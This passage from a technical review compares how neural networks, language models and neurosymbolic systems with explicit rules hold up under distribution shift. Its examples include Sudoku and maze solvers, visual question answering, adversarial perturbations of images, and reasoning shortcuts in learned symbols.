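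Stacey and colleagues then tried to recover the losses by replacing up to 500 training examples for each of the three possible answers, keeping the total at 10,000. In one method, they ran the fine-tuned model on a further 10,000 SNLI examples and chose those it predicted with the least confidence. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the harder sets by 1.45 points, a little over a quarter of what it had lost. The gain was not statistically significant with five training runs, but it was with 20.

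In another method, the model wrote new examples on a variety of subjects before fine-tuning. Short, simple examples recovered all the accuracy GPT-4o-mini had lost on the easier sets but slightly lowered its accuracy on the harder ones. Longer, more complex examples recovered about a quarter of the loss on the harder sets for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, but made Command R slightly worse there. Examples about a test set's own subjects helped no more on that set than examples about other subjects, so the benefit probably came from greater variety. Variety also helped in some of the experiments with models trained from scratch.

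Large models kept a considerable advantage over older ones on the harder sets, even after fine-tuning. DeBERTa-large, a much smaller language model fine-tuned on about 550,000 SNLI examples, scored 93.1% on SNLI and 48.4% on the harder sets. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower on SNLI but 11 points higher on the harder sets. This looks like effective robustness, but Stacey and colleagues caution that the large models may have been trained on some of the test sets.

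### New months, users and regions

Shifts between datasets only approximate the changes that a deployed model encounters. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied these changes in WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people contributed between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to OpenAI models. They sorted the English requests by period, region and user group. Each group contained people who started at a similar time and sent a similar number of requests a day. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each of 27 selections of requests and replies, and tested the resulting 81 models in 192 combinations of training and test data.

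The "73% average loss" reported in the paper is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the models lost, not a fall in accuracy. In each comparison, a model and a rival answered the same request, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The rival had the same base model, but its fine-tuning data included the test period or came from the test's user group or region. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of their comparisons, so a 42% loss in the first row of this table would mean that the model and its rival performed equally well.

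| What differed | Similarity of requests | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, compares how two sets of texts are distributed over a model's internal representations. It is close to 1 for similar sets, and random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

Training on older data hurt models only slightly on average, though they tended to lose more comparisons as the gap in time grew. Models lost twice as often across user groups as across periods, which is puzzling because requests from different user groups were more alike. Likewise, requests from Tokyo and California had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average for periods, but a model trained on the Tokyo requests lost 77% of its comparisons on the Californian ones.

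The design of the tests probably explains much of this. In the tests over time, the rival model was trained on a random sample from every month up to and including the tested one. For a test on the eighth month, only about an eighth of its training data came from that month, and the rest resembled the other model's data. In the tests on user groups and regions, all of the rival model's training data came from the tested group or region, which gave it a much larger advantage.

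Near-copies may have added to that advantage. Seegmiller and Preum removed repeated requests and kept training and test requests apart, but they noticed that heavy users often fill in the same template repeatedly. A model trained on many requests from one template is well prepared for the next, so it may beat the other model even if that model is no less capable than before. A useful control would compare, head to head, two models trained on different samples from the same group. Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity of random samples but report no loss rates for them.

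The study is good evidence that a small model tuned to one group of users serves a second group less well than a model tuned to that second group. It does not measure the size of the difference, because a slightly worse reply and a useless one both count as a loss. The results may not extend to general chatbots, whose developers can train on far more varied requests.

### What is new to a model trained on the web

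The distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is clear when a model has trained on one collection, but much less clear when it has trained on a large part of the web. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests. If that assumption is wrong, a high score may reflect similar cases in the training data.

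Image researchers have examined the problem more closely. For years, they tested robustness with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to clean photographs. These corruptions were new to models trained only on ImageNet. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. They searched LAION, a huge collection of web images used for training, and easily found pictures with distortions like those in ImageNet-C.

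Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The new test is about 70 from LAION on a measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower scores of current models as evidence that the distortions are new to the models. This is weaker evidence, because a picture covered in stickers would be hard to recognise even for a model that had seen thousands like it.

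In another experiment, they separated novelty from difficulty. They fine-tuned a large model, pre-trained on LAION, on other photographs with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
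| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy on the distorted pictures rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean ones hardly changed. Anyone who saw the scores but not the training data would conclude that the second model was far more robust. Including the distortions in training can alone raise accuracy by about 30 points. The remaining 12-point shortfall is probably due mostly to the difficulty of the distorted pictures, since the distortions were no longer new to the model.

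Coverage does not fully explain the robustness of large vision models. Li and colleagues tested 58 models without this special training and 19 people who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. If the distortions are rare on the web, these models must have generalised to them from other pictures.

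A more direct test is to remove the relevant training examples and train again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, in *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023). They removed the LAION training images that most resembled several shifted test sets. The retrained model did worse on some of the tests, but its accuracy stayed high overall. In a later study, *In search of forgotten domain generalization* (2024), they removed whole styles, so that a model trained only on natural photographs had to recognise drawings and other renditions. The model lost a substantial part of its robustness. Apparently, a model doesn't need a close match for each test picture, but it benefits greatly from training on images in the same style.

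Both studies concern images, and the corresponding experiment on a large language model would require retraining it without, say, all legal or medical text. Testing on text written after training ended avoids this retraining, because the model can't have seen that text. WildChat does not quite meet this condition in Seegmiller and Preum's study. The fine-tuning data did not include the later months, but Qwen2.5 came out after the last of the requests, so its pre-training data could have included some of them. Later text also mixes two kinds of shift. New phrasing and new topics are covariate shift, while a question about who holds an office may have a new correct answer. No amount of earlier data can supply that answer, so a model has to get it from elsewhere, for example by retrieving a current document.

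## Neural networks with explicit rules on harder and larger puzzles

Natural distribution shifts usually change several things at once, sometimes including the correct answers. Puzzles avoid much of this problem because researchers can make them harder or larger without changing the rules that determine the solution. A Sudoku with 20 givens, for example, has the same rules as one with 40. Researchers can therefore compare networks that learn the rules from solved examples with solvers that apply written rules.

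### How four Sudoku systems work

SATNet (2019) learns the rules and stores them as numbers inside a network. Its name comes from satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Sudoku has 729 such values, one for each statement of the form "this cell contains this digit". An exact solver sets each value to true or false, while SATNet represents it as a direction in a space of many dimensions. It looks for the directions that best fit the learned conditions, then rounds them to true or false. Small changes to the conditions cause small changes to the directions, so ordinary training can adjust the conditions until the solutions match the examples. But the directions may fit the conditions only approximately, and rounding them can produce an illegal grid.

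A recurrent relational network treats the Sudoku grid as 81 linked cells. Each cell repeatedly sends a message to the 20 cells that share its row, column or box, and updates its own state from the messages it receives. The links specify which cells affect one another, but the network has to learn from examples that linked cells must contain different digits. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) credits these networks with showing that repeated updates can solve Sudoku.

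Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced AKOrN, which borrows from a physical model of how oscillators fall into step. The state z of each cell is a set of points on spheres. At every step, the network updates cell i by the rule

zᵢ ← normalise(zᵢ + η[Ωzᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼzⱼ)]).

Here cᵢ is a constant push that depends on the cell's given digit, if it has one, and Jᵢⱼ is the learned influence of cell j on cell i. Ω rotates the points, η is the step size, and Proj keeps only the part of the push that runs along the sphere. After the last step, the network converts each state into a digit. Blank cells start at random positions, so separate runs on one puzzle can give different answers. AKOrN chooses among them by energy, a number that is lower when the states fit their inputs and one another.

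Like the Sudoku readers of Mulamba and colleagues, NeurASP uses a network to read the digits and a solver to apply written rules. The rules state conditions in a language called answer set programming, and the solver finds sets of facts that meet them.

### Fewer given digits

Miyato and colleagues compared how nine networks handled a shift in the number of givens. The training puzzles had 31 to 42 givens and the shifted puzzles had 17 to 34. This table shows the percentage of grids that six of the networks completed correctly.

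| | 31–42 givens | 17–34 givens |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| Transformer | 98.6% | 5.2% |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Repeated attention (ItrSA) | 95.7% | 34.4% |
| IRED (improves its answer in steps) | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN with voting | 100% | 89.5% |

The in-distribution scores differ by less than five points, while the scores under distribution shift differ by 86 points. SATNet's score could have collapsed because it learned the wrong rules, or because its approximate search fails when there are more blanks to fill. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

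A system can learn the rules from examples and then apply them exactly. The method in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) learns constraints from solved grids and passes them to an exact solver. In every training run, the system solved all 1,000 test puzzles, each with 17 givens, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. The training puzzles had 17 to 34 givens, so this was not the same shift. But if the learned rules are exactly right, an exact solver cannot return a wrong grid, however few givens there are.

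Much of AKOrN's advantage comes from extra computation at test time. Miyato and colleagues trained it with 16 steps per puzzle, and running it for more steps raised its accuracy on the shifted puzzles from 17% to 52%. Choosing the lowest-energy answer from 4,096 runs raised it to 89.5%. Only the AKOrN row of the table includes this kind of selection, and with a single run AKOrN did worse than IRED. Extra steps also helped the repeated-attention network on the shifted puzzles, but lowered its accuracy on the familiar ones from 99.3% to 95.7%.

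The two sets may differ in more than difficulty because they come from different collections, and their ranges overlap at 31 to 34 givens. The number of givens is also only a rough measure of difficulty. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) found that a network learned to solve puzzles from the 17–34 collection faster than puzzles from its own random generator, and suggests that the collection may favour simpler cases. Two ranges are also too few to show whether accuracy falls gradually as the number of givens decreases.

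The failures in this test are easy to detect. Each puzzle has one solution and the networks receive the givens as symbols, so every wrong grid must break a rule or change a given. If a checker screened AKOrN's output, the system would solve 89.5% of the shifted puzzles and abstain on the rest. With the same checker, even SATNet would have perfect fidelity, although it would answer only 3.2% of the puzzles.

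### The case for written rules

Kong and colleagues use these results to argue that networks should work with explicit rules when somebody can state the hard constraints, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Sudoku meets the first two conditions, and they argue that scheduling, configuration and compliance checking often meet all three.

In Kong and colleagues' loop of network, checker and solver, a failed check also guides the next attempt. The checker returns a specific error, for example that two cells in row 3 both contain 5, and the network receives it as part of its next input, without retraining. The network can't bypass the checker. Kong and colleagues contrast this with language models that control when to call a tool, which may skip the call or fail to use the result.

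They also say that a purely neural system would refute their position if its violation rate were below 1% on a shifted benchmark chosen in advance. The system must not use a solver or checker when it answers, and its architecture must not enforce the rules.

Their main example of the alternative is NeurASP, with 100% rule satisfaction. This figure takes the digits as the network reads them, and it would be 100% on any set of puzzles because the solver is sound. AKOrN's 89.5% measures correct solutions by a network that had to learn the rules from examples. The networks in the table receive digits as symbols, whereas NeurASP reads them from images. The two results therefore differ in the task, the information supplied and the measure.

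Kong and colleagues call NeurASP a control baseline and regard the mismatch as the point of the comparison, because writing the rules down removes the need to learn them. That is a good engineering argument, but a solver's success is not evidence about how well networks can learn rules, just as the success of a hand-written program on DataAlchemy's letter strings would not be.

Their comparison of training data has a more serious problem. They report that NeurASP needs 25 training examples, while a recurrent relational network needs 216,000 and still collapses under the same shift. These two figures for the recurrent relational network appear to come from different training sets. The collapse to 28.6% comes from a network trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 givens. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems* describes the network's original dataset as 180,000 training puzzles and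 18,000 test puzzles, all with 17 to 34 givens, and another 18,000 for validation would bring the total to 216,000. The hard puzzles are in-distribution for a network trained on this larger dataset, so the two figures do not show that a large amount of data fails to help.

The loop would also save no time on ordinary Sudoku. Kong and colleagues call the network the fast path and the solver a fallback, but they estimate that the network takes about 10 milliseconds, over 200 times as long as the solver needs for the hardest puzzles. The 89.5% they assign to the fast path also depends on AKOrN's 4,096 runs. A network that proposes answers is useful only where search is slow enough for a good guess to save time, or where no solver can read the input.

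The evidence from other fields concerns the value of checking answers, and none of it is presented as a distribution shift. The closest example is a delivery problem with 100 stops, each with a time window. One neural method produced routes that broke the constraints in 38.22% of cases, and a later method that repeatedly repairs its routes reduced this to 0.03%. In programming, GPT-4's success rate on a standard benchmark rose from 80% to 91% when it revised its code after running tests. It had written those tests itself, so passing them did not guarantee a correct program.

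### Networks that nearly pass the refutation test

Kong and colleagues claim that purely neural systems break the rules in more than 10% of shifted cases and that more computation at test time can't eliminate the violations. Their best evidence was AKOrN's 10.5% error rate, but later work on the same shift has reduced the error considerably.

Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026), in *C-voting*, kept AKOrN's trained network and changed only the method for choosing among its 4,096 answers. Choosing the answer with the highest average confidence over the blank cells raised accuracy to 94.4%. (In their introduction they attribute the same score to ItrSA++, their own network, but the experiment they describe uses AKOrN.) Much of AKOrN's remaining error had therefore come from choosing the wrong answer when a better one was available.

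*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid in which each cell takes input only from the three-by-three block around it, and the same small network updates every cell. Information about a digit therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour to reach the other end of its row. The cells update at random times, and training includes noise and deliberate damage to their states. Etcheverry and colleagues found that these disturbances were important for generalisation, probably because they teach the network to recover from states that are nearly right.

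| | One run | With voting | Runs in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, lowest energy | 51.7% | 89.5% | 4,096 |
| AKOrN, highest confidence | | 94.4% | 4,096 |
| Neural cellular automaton | 66.1% | 98.5% | 2,048 |

The automaton had an error rate of 1.5%, just above the limit of 1%. The automaton used no solver or checker, and it used about a quarter of AKOrN's computation. Its design keeps the givens fixed, which under a strict reading might count as enforcing part of the specification, but the network learned the 27 rules about rows, columns and boxes. The claim that violations stay above 10% no longer holds, and after a fall from 10.5% to 1.5% in two years, they seem unlikely to stay above 1% permanently.

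A network that passed the test would refute the position as Kong and colleagues state it, but would hardly affect their practical advice. A Sudoku checker runs in less than a microsecond, so it would still be worth using with a network that got one in 200 puzzles wrong. The test excludes the checker to measure what networks can learn without it, but there is no reason to leave it out of a system in use.

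Etcheverry and colleagues also trained an automaton on pictures of Sudoku puzzles. This makes the comparison with NeurASP fairer, since both systems have to read digits. With one run per puzzle, the automaton solved 87.8% of new easy puzzles but only 18.9% of hard ones. The evidence for using a separate solver is still strong for a task that combines reading with reasoning.

### Whether networks can detect their own errors

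Kong and colleagues' further claim that extra computation provides no way to tell correct answers from wrong ones is too strong for Sudoku. Voting works only because low energy or high confidence tends to accompany correct answers, and Kubo and colleagues found that their network was usually less confident when it was wrong. A confidence threshold could make the network abstain on some puzzles it would otherwise get wrong, but unlike a checker, it could not guarantee that the remaining answers were correct.

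Confidence is much less useful for detecting errors on mazes. In *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) tested a small network on finding the shortest path through each of 1,000 mazes. It gave 72 wrong answers, and in 71 of them it was confident about every cell. A confidence threshold would therefore miss most of its errors, even though these mazes came from the same collection as the training mazes. A checker helps here too, but confirming that a path is the shortest takes more work than confirming that it avoids the walls.

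### Small recursive models and very hard Sudoku

The network in the maze test was the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has only a few million parameters. It is one of several small models that repeatedly revise a draft answer. For a puzzle x, TRM keeps a draft y and working notes z. It updates the notes several times from x, y and z, then updates the draft from y and z, and repeats the cycle.

These models have done very well on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of difficult puzzles. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) describes the official split as 1,000 puzzles for training and 422,786 for testing. An early recursive model, HRM, solved 55.0%, and TRM reportedly solved 87.4%. According to Etcheverry and colleagues, a version of TRM that chooses among 100 randomised runs reached 98.8%. The scores are not exactly comparable, because some researchers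 tested on a small sample of the puzzles.

High scores on Sudoku-Extreme can't satisfy the refutation test, because the training and test puzzles come from the same collection. They do help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty. The neural cellular automaton solved 92.7% of these puzzles after training on similar ones, compared with 98.5% of the shifted set, so some puzzles are evidently hard for such a network even after it has trained on others like them.

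Language models did much worse in the available tests. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists a score of 0% on Sudoku-Extreme for every large reasoning model in its comparison, including DeepSeek-R1, and concludes that pretraining alone doesn't transfer to this kind of reasoning. But the scores come from earlier papers and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Kong and colleagues cite a score of 33% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on the challenge set of Sudoku-Bench. That benchmark consists of Sudoku variants, so a model also has to understand unfamiliar rules. A solver can't attempt such a puzzle until somebody has translated its rules into a specification.

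### Larger grids and longer paths

Larger grids are a harder test than fewer given digits. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) trained recursive models on nine-by-nine Sudoku and tested them on other sizes without further training. The paper's own model, SE-RRM, treats all digits alike by design, so renaming the digits in a puzzle renames them the same way in the answer. This encodes a symmetry of the rules without stating the rules. With enough computation, the model solved 98.8% of difficult nine-by-nine puzzles.

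It solved none of the larger puzzles. It got 52% of cells right on 16-by-16 grids and 31% on 25-by-25 grids, compared with the 6% and 4% expected from random guessing. TRM's score of 87.4% came from a version that accepts only one grid size, so that version couldn't be tested on larger grids.

Solvers also have trouble at this size. The 25-by-25 test used 42 puzzles because Z3, a general-purpose solver, solved only 42 of the 100 available. Z3's success rate therefore fell by 58 points, while the network lost nearly all of its accuracy, even though it was tested only on puzzles that Z3 had solved. A sound solver gives no answer when its search fails, whereas the network fills in a grid that breaks the rules.

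A purely neural system did far better on mazes. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a cellular automaton with about 10,000 parameters on nine-by-nine mazes, then ran the same update rule on larger grids for more steps.

| Maze size | DeepThink, an earlier network | Neural cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 59 × 59 | 97.3% | 100% |
| 201 × 201 | 74.0% | 100% |

The largest mazes have about 500 times the area of the training mazes, and the test included 1,000 of them. The automaton appears to have learned a general procedure, in which activity spreads along every path and then retreats from the dead ends.

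This result meets the numerical limit in the refutation test, but the architecture helps considerably. Walls block the flow of information by design, so the network doesn't have to learn that paths can't cross them. Each cell also needs information only from its immediate neighbours, whatever the maze's size, whereas a larger Sudoku has new symbols and longer rows. Finding a path through a maze is also computationally much easier than solving a general Sudoku. The result is strong evidence that a network can learn an exact rule from small cases when its design suits the task, but weaker evidence about combinatorial problems.

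### Learning rules that apply at every size

Neural Logic Machines aim for the same kind of generalisation in problems about objects and relations. They store facts as tables of probabilities, such as the probability that one number in a list is smaller than another. Small networks combine these tables, using the same weights for every object or pair. The trained weights therefore apply both to a list of 10 numbers, which has 90 ordered pairs, and to a list of 50, which has 2,450. Marra and colleagues cite these machines as having generalised from small training cases to larger ones in sorting and reasoning about graphs. The machines learn the rules for sorting, so this is evidence for learning rules in a suitable architecture rather than for giving a solver a written specification.

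Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, with a system that learned explicit logical rules alongside its neural network. One task was to add two numbers shown as rows of handwritten digits. For example, the system might train on two- or three-digit numbers and be tested on five- or six-digit ones. The other task was to choose the best next move in the Tower of Hanoi, with more disks in the test than in training.

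The network first learns to recognise digits in the first task and to compare two disks in the second. Training then alternates between two steps. The first step searches for rules, starting with ones that allow every combination of symbols and answers and removing combinations that the examples make unlikely. The search favours rules that fit the examples while allowing as few combinations as possible. The second step adjusts the network so that its symbols agree better with the most plausible rules. Liu and colleagues report that their system did much better than both plain networks and earlier neurosymbolic systems on the two tasks.

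This comparison is fairer than the one with NeurASP because the system learns the rules, although the initial training does tell the network what its symbols mean. The improvement is evidence that explicit rules can help even when nobody supplies them. Accuracy still depends on the length of the sum, however, because each extra digit adds another chance of a misreading.

Rules that fit small cases can also be wrong for larger ones. For the Tower of Hanoi, Liu and colleagues suggest three symbols that don't depend on the number of disks, each comparing the top disks on one pair of pegs. In the standard puzzle, these comparisons do not determine the best move. When all the disks are on the first peg, the best first move is to the target peg if the number of disks is odd and to the spare peg if it is even, but the three comparisons are the same in both cases. A rule learned only from towers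 with odd numbers of disks could therefore fit every training example and still fail when one disk is added.

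## Neural networks with explicit rules on changed images and symbols

Most of the puzzle tests changed the images but kept the same symbols. New handwriting or new kinds of picture affect the step that translates images into symbols, where a small loss of accuracy can cause a large one for the whole system, as in the example with 30 clues.

### Questions about photographs

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) compares two kinds of system that answer questions about photographs, such as "How many images have 2 bottles?" The end-to-end networks take the question and the photographs and output an answer. In the neurosymbolic systems, a language model turns the question into a short program, and a trained image model turns each photograph into a scene graph, which lists the objects in it with their attributes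 and relations. An interpreter then runs the program on the scene graphs.

In four tests, the researchers added unrelated pictures, changed words in the question, asked for new combinations of familiar elements, and moved from one collection of questions (GQA) to another (VQA). This table shows some of the results. The end-to-end network is LXMERT in the rows containing "GQA" and VisualBERT in the others.

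| Change | End-to-end before | End-to-end after | Neurosymbolic before | Neurosymbolic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures added, yes-or-no questions | 72.1% | 52.5% | 70.9% | 70.8% |
| Different object in the question (GQA) | 83.9% | 66.5% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| "At least" becomes "less than" | 87.6% | 21.1% | 75.1% | 52.3% |
| "At least" becomes "no less than", counting | 53.3% | 54.0% | 48.9% | 23.7% |
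| New type of question (a choice between two objects) | 62.6% | 1.6% | 62.0% | 46.2% |
| GQA to VQA, yes-or-no questions | 90.6% | 86.4% | 78.6% | 52.0% |
| GQA to VQA, open questions | 81.8% | 78.7% | 60.1% | 8.3% |

For the first row, the researchers put each picture of a set among random unrelated ones, asked the original question each time and combined the answers. VisualBERT answered "no" to 93% of these questions, apparently because that answer usually went with irrelevant pictures in training. The neurosymbolic system makes a separate scene graph for every picture, so the unrelated ones hardly affect its computation.

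The results for "at least" are more mixed. Changing it to "less than" reverses the correct answer, so a network that ignored the change would score about 12%, and VisualBERT did little better. The neurosymbolic system fell less, to 52%, which is about what guessing would give. When the new wording kept the old meaning, the neurosymbolic system lost half its accuracy on counting questions, while VisualBERT lost none. But the neurosymbolic system recovered quickly once training included five examples of the new wording, while VisualBERT improved slowly.

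The system succeeded on new types of question only after the researchers redesigned its programming language, so some of the generalisation came from them. In the original language, choosing between "a branch or a swing" required an operation that never occurred in training, and the system scored 0% on all three types of question that the researchers had left out of training. They then split the operations into reusable parts, which reduced the number of operations from 33 to 17. The new system beat VisualBERT on two of the three types.

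The advantage reversed on VQA. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 examples and found that more than 75% of the programs were still correct. The main problem was the scene graphs. About 80% of the programs failed because they couldn't find an object they needed, compared with about 5% on GQA. Some objects were hard to detect in the new pictures, and others had the wrong name, so a program might look for a "mattress" where the scene graph listed a "bed". On GQA the researchers had solved the naming problem with a dictionary that matched names such as "bird" and "parrot", but they had built it from GQA's training examples.

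A missing object causes an error, so these failures are easy to detect. If we treat them as abstentions, the system answered about 20% of the open questions and got roughly 42% of those right. The yes-or-no score hides these failures, because 52% of the answers were correct even though only about 22% of the programs found their objects. Most of the correct answers must therefore have been defaults or guesses. The comparison also favours LXMERT, because its pretraining included questions from both collections.

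### Noise and deliberate attacks

A neurosymbolic system doesn't need a specially trained network to read its symbols. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares large pretrained models that only received a prompt, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, with networks trained for each task. Both kinds of model pass the symbols they read to a written program.

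The researchers then added 3% Gaussian noise, which changes the pixels slightly at random but leaves the images readable to people. On handwritten arithmetic, the trained system lost 21 points of accuracy and the prompted one lost 6. On identifying plants from their leaves, they lost 11 and 6 points, respectively.

Before the noise, however, the best trained system was 25 points ahead on arithmetic and 31 points ahead on leaves. If the noise test used the same systems, the trained ones were still ahead by about 10 and 26 points with the noise. A third task, adding five handwritten digits, is the only one on which Stein and colleagues report that the noise pushed the trained system below the prompted one. Both kinds of system use written programs, so the prompted systems' smaller losses are evidence for broad training data rather than for rules. Noisy pictures are common on the web, so they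 were probably less of a shift for the pretrained models.

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested systems against deliberate attacks. They compared systems built with Scallop, a tool that lets training signals pass through a logic program to the network that reads the symbols, with plain networks that had the same image or sound layers. The attacker had full access to the system and computed the small change to each input that would do the most damage. The last two columns give the share of its original accuracy that each system lost.

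| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Scallop | Lost, plain | Lost, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Classify everyday photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
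| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

The program helped on the digit tasks and mostly hurt elsewhere. A likely reason is that on the digit tasks a plain network has to learn addition or counting as well as reading, and an attack can exploit its imperfect arithmetic. To identify a leaf, a plain network only has to map a picture to a name. A program that works from the leaf's shape, edge and texture therefore saves little learning, and an attacker needs to change only one of these symbols.

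Ordinary corruptions such as fog and rotation are closer to a natural shift. When the task was adding three digits, they reduced the plain network's accuracy by 48% and Scallop's by 35%. On photographs and leaves, the two systems' losses differed by less than one percentage point.

The path task had the worst result, and Richards and colleagues found out why by plotting the symbols. The network was supposed to mark the dots and the connections between neighbouring points so that the program could check for a path. Instead, it signalled the answer by switching one dot on or off at a fixed place. It did as well as the plain network on ordinary images, but its symbols did not represent the dots and lines in the picture.

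### Right answers from wrong symbols

The network in the path task had learned a reasoning shortcut, in which a model satisfies the stated rules but its symbols don't have their intended meanings. In a simple example from Marra and colleagues, a network has to label three images of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is a rule that the first two labels must add up to the third.

If the images show 2, 3 and 5, the correct labels satisfy the rule, but so do the labels 0, 0 and 0. A network that labels every image 0 satisfies the rule on every possible example, so the training penalty is zero and training doesn't change the network, even if more images are collected.

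Giving the network the actual sum of the first two digits removes this solution. Two images of 0 with the sum 0 must both get the label 0, because no digit is negative. An image of 0 and an image of 7 with the sum 7 then determine the label for 7. But if the training set leaves out such pairs, other shortcuts may remain. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that in MNIST-EvenOdd, a standard test, a network can read every pair with the sum 10 as 8 and 2.

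*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with more serious consequences. A self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose its network labels both as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should, so testing its actions would not reveal the error, even if the test set covered every situation.

Now suppose an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency if nobody is in the road. A pedestrian steps out, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on. The new rule is correct and the program applies it correctly, but changing the rule exposes an error in the network that the old rule hid. This can happen even if the images haven't changed.

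Marconato and colleagues also show how to count shortcuts in an idealised setting, by listing the situations that occur in training and counting the ways of reading them that always lead to the correct answer. The car can meet four situations: an empty road with no red light, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. The network must read the first correctly, since only that reading allows the car to go. It can read each of the other three in any of the three ways that make the car stop, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, only one of which is right.

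The same method shows how much some of the proposed remedies would help in this example.

| What the network trains on | Readings that fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Correct actions for the car | 27 |
| The same, and the symbols must allow it to reconstruct the image | 6 |
| Correct actions for both the car and the ambulance | 4 |
| Both tasks, with reconstruction | 2 |
| Correct symbols for all four situations | 1 |

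Reconstruction forces different situations to have different symbols, so it rules out labelling everything 0. A network can still swap the symbols for red lights and pedestrians unless it is also trained on the ambulance's rule. The three wrong readings that then remain concern only whether a light is red when there is also a pedestrian. This doesn't affect either vehicle's action, but it could matter under a third rule.

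Engineers can't always do this count in practice. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between red lights and pedestrians. It also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every task.

### Measured rates and remedies

DeepProbLog uses a neural network to assign a probability to each possible symbol. It then calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that give that answer under the rules. For two images with the sum 10, training therefore rewards the reading "2 and 8" as much as "4 and 6".

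*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used F1 to measure how well the system recognised its symbols. F1 is high only if the system finds most instances of a symbol and rarely reports it wrongly. DeepProbLog's average F1 was 4% on MNIST-EvenOdd and 25% on Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes. A method that compares new images with one labelled example of each symbol raised these scores to 96% and 94%.

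Researchers chose these tasks to study shortcuts, so the low scores do not measure how often shortcuts occur in ordinary use. Preparing the ten labelled digits for the remedy takes less than a minute. But the theoretical support for the remedy depends on the assumption that images of the same symbol lie close together in the network's internal representation. This assumption is more plausible for separate digits than for pedestrians, who may be partly hidden, far away or on bicycles.

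Stein and colleagues looked for wrong symbols on more varied tasks. They checked the trained system's symbols on the questions that it got right and the prompted system got wrong. The symbols were correct in 0% of these cases on family relations, 14% on pictures of simple objects and 16% on leaves. The trained system's advantage on these questions therefore rarely came from identifying symbols more accurately.

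These percentages are not overall rates because they exclude all questions that both systems answered correctly. The figure for leaves also depends on human judges, who often disagreed. In some cases the written program was wrong, so only incorrect symbols could produce the right answer. One family puzzle, for example, got the right answer only because the trained system added a son who didn't exist.

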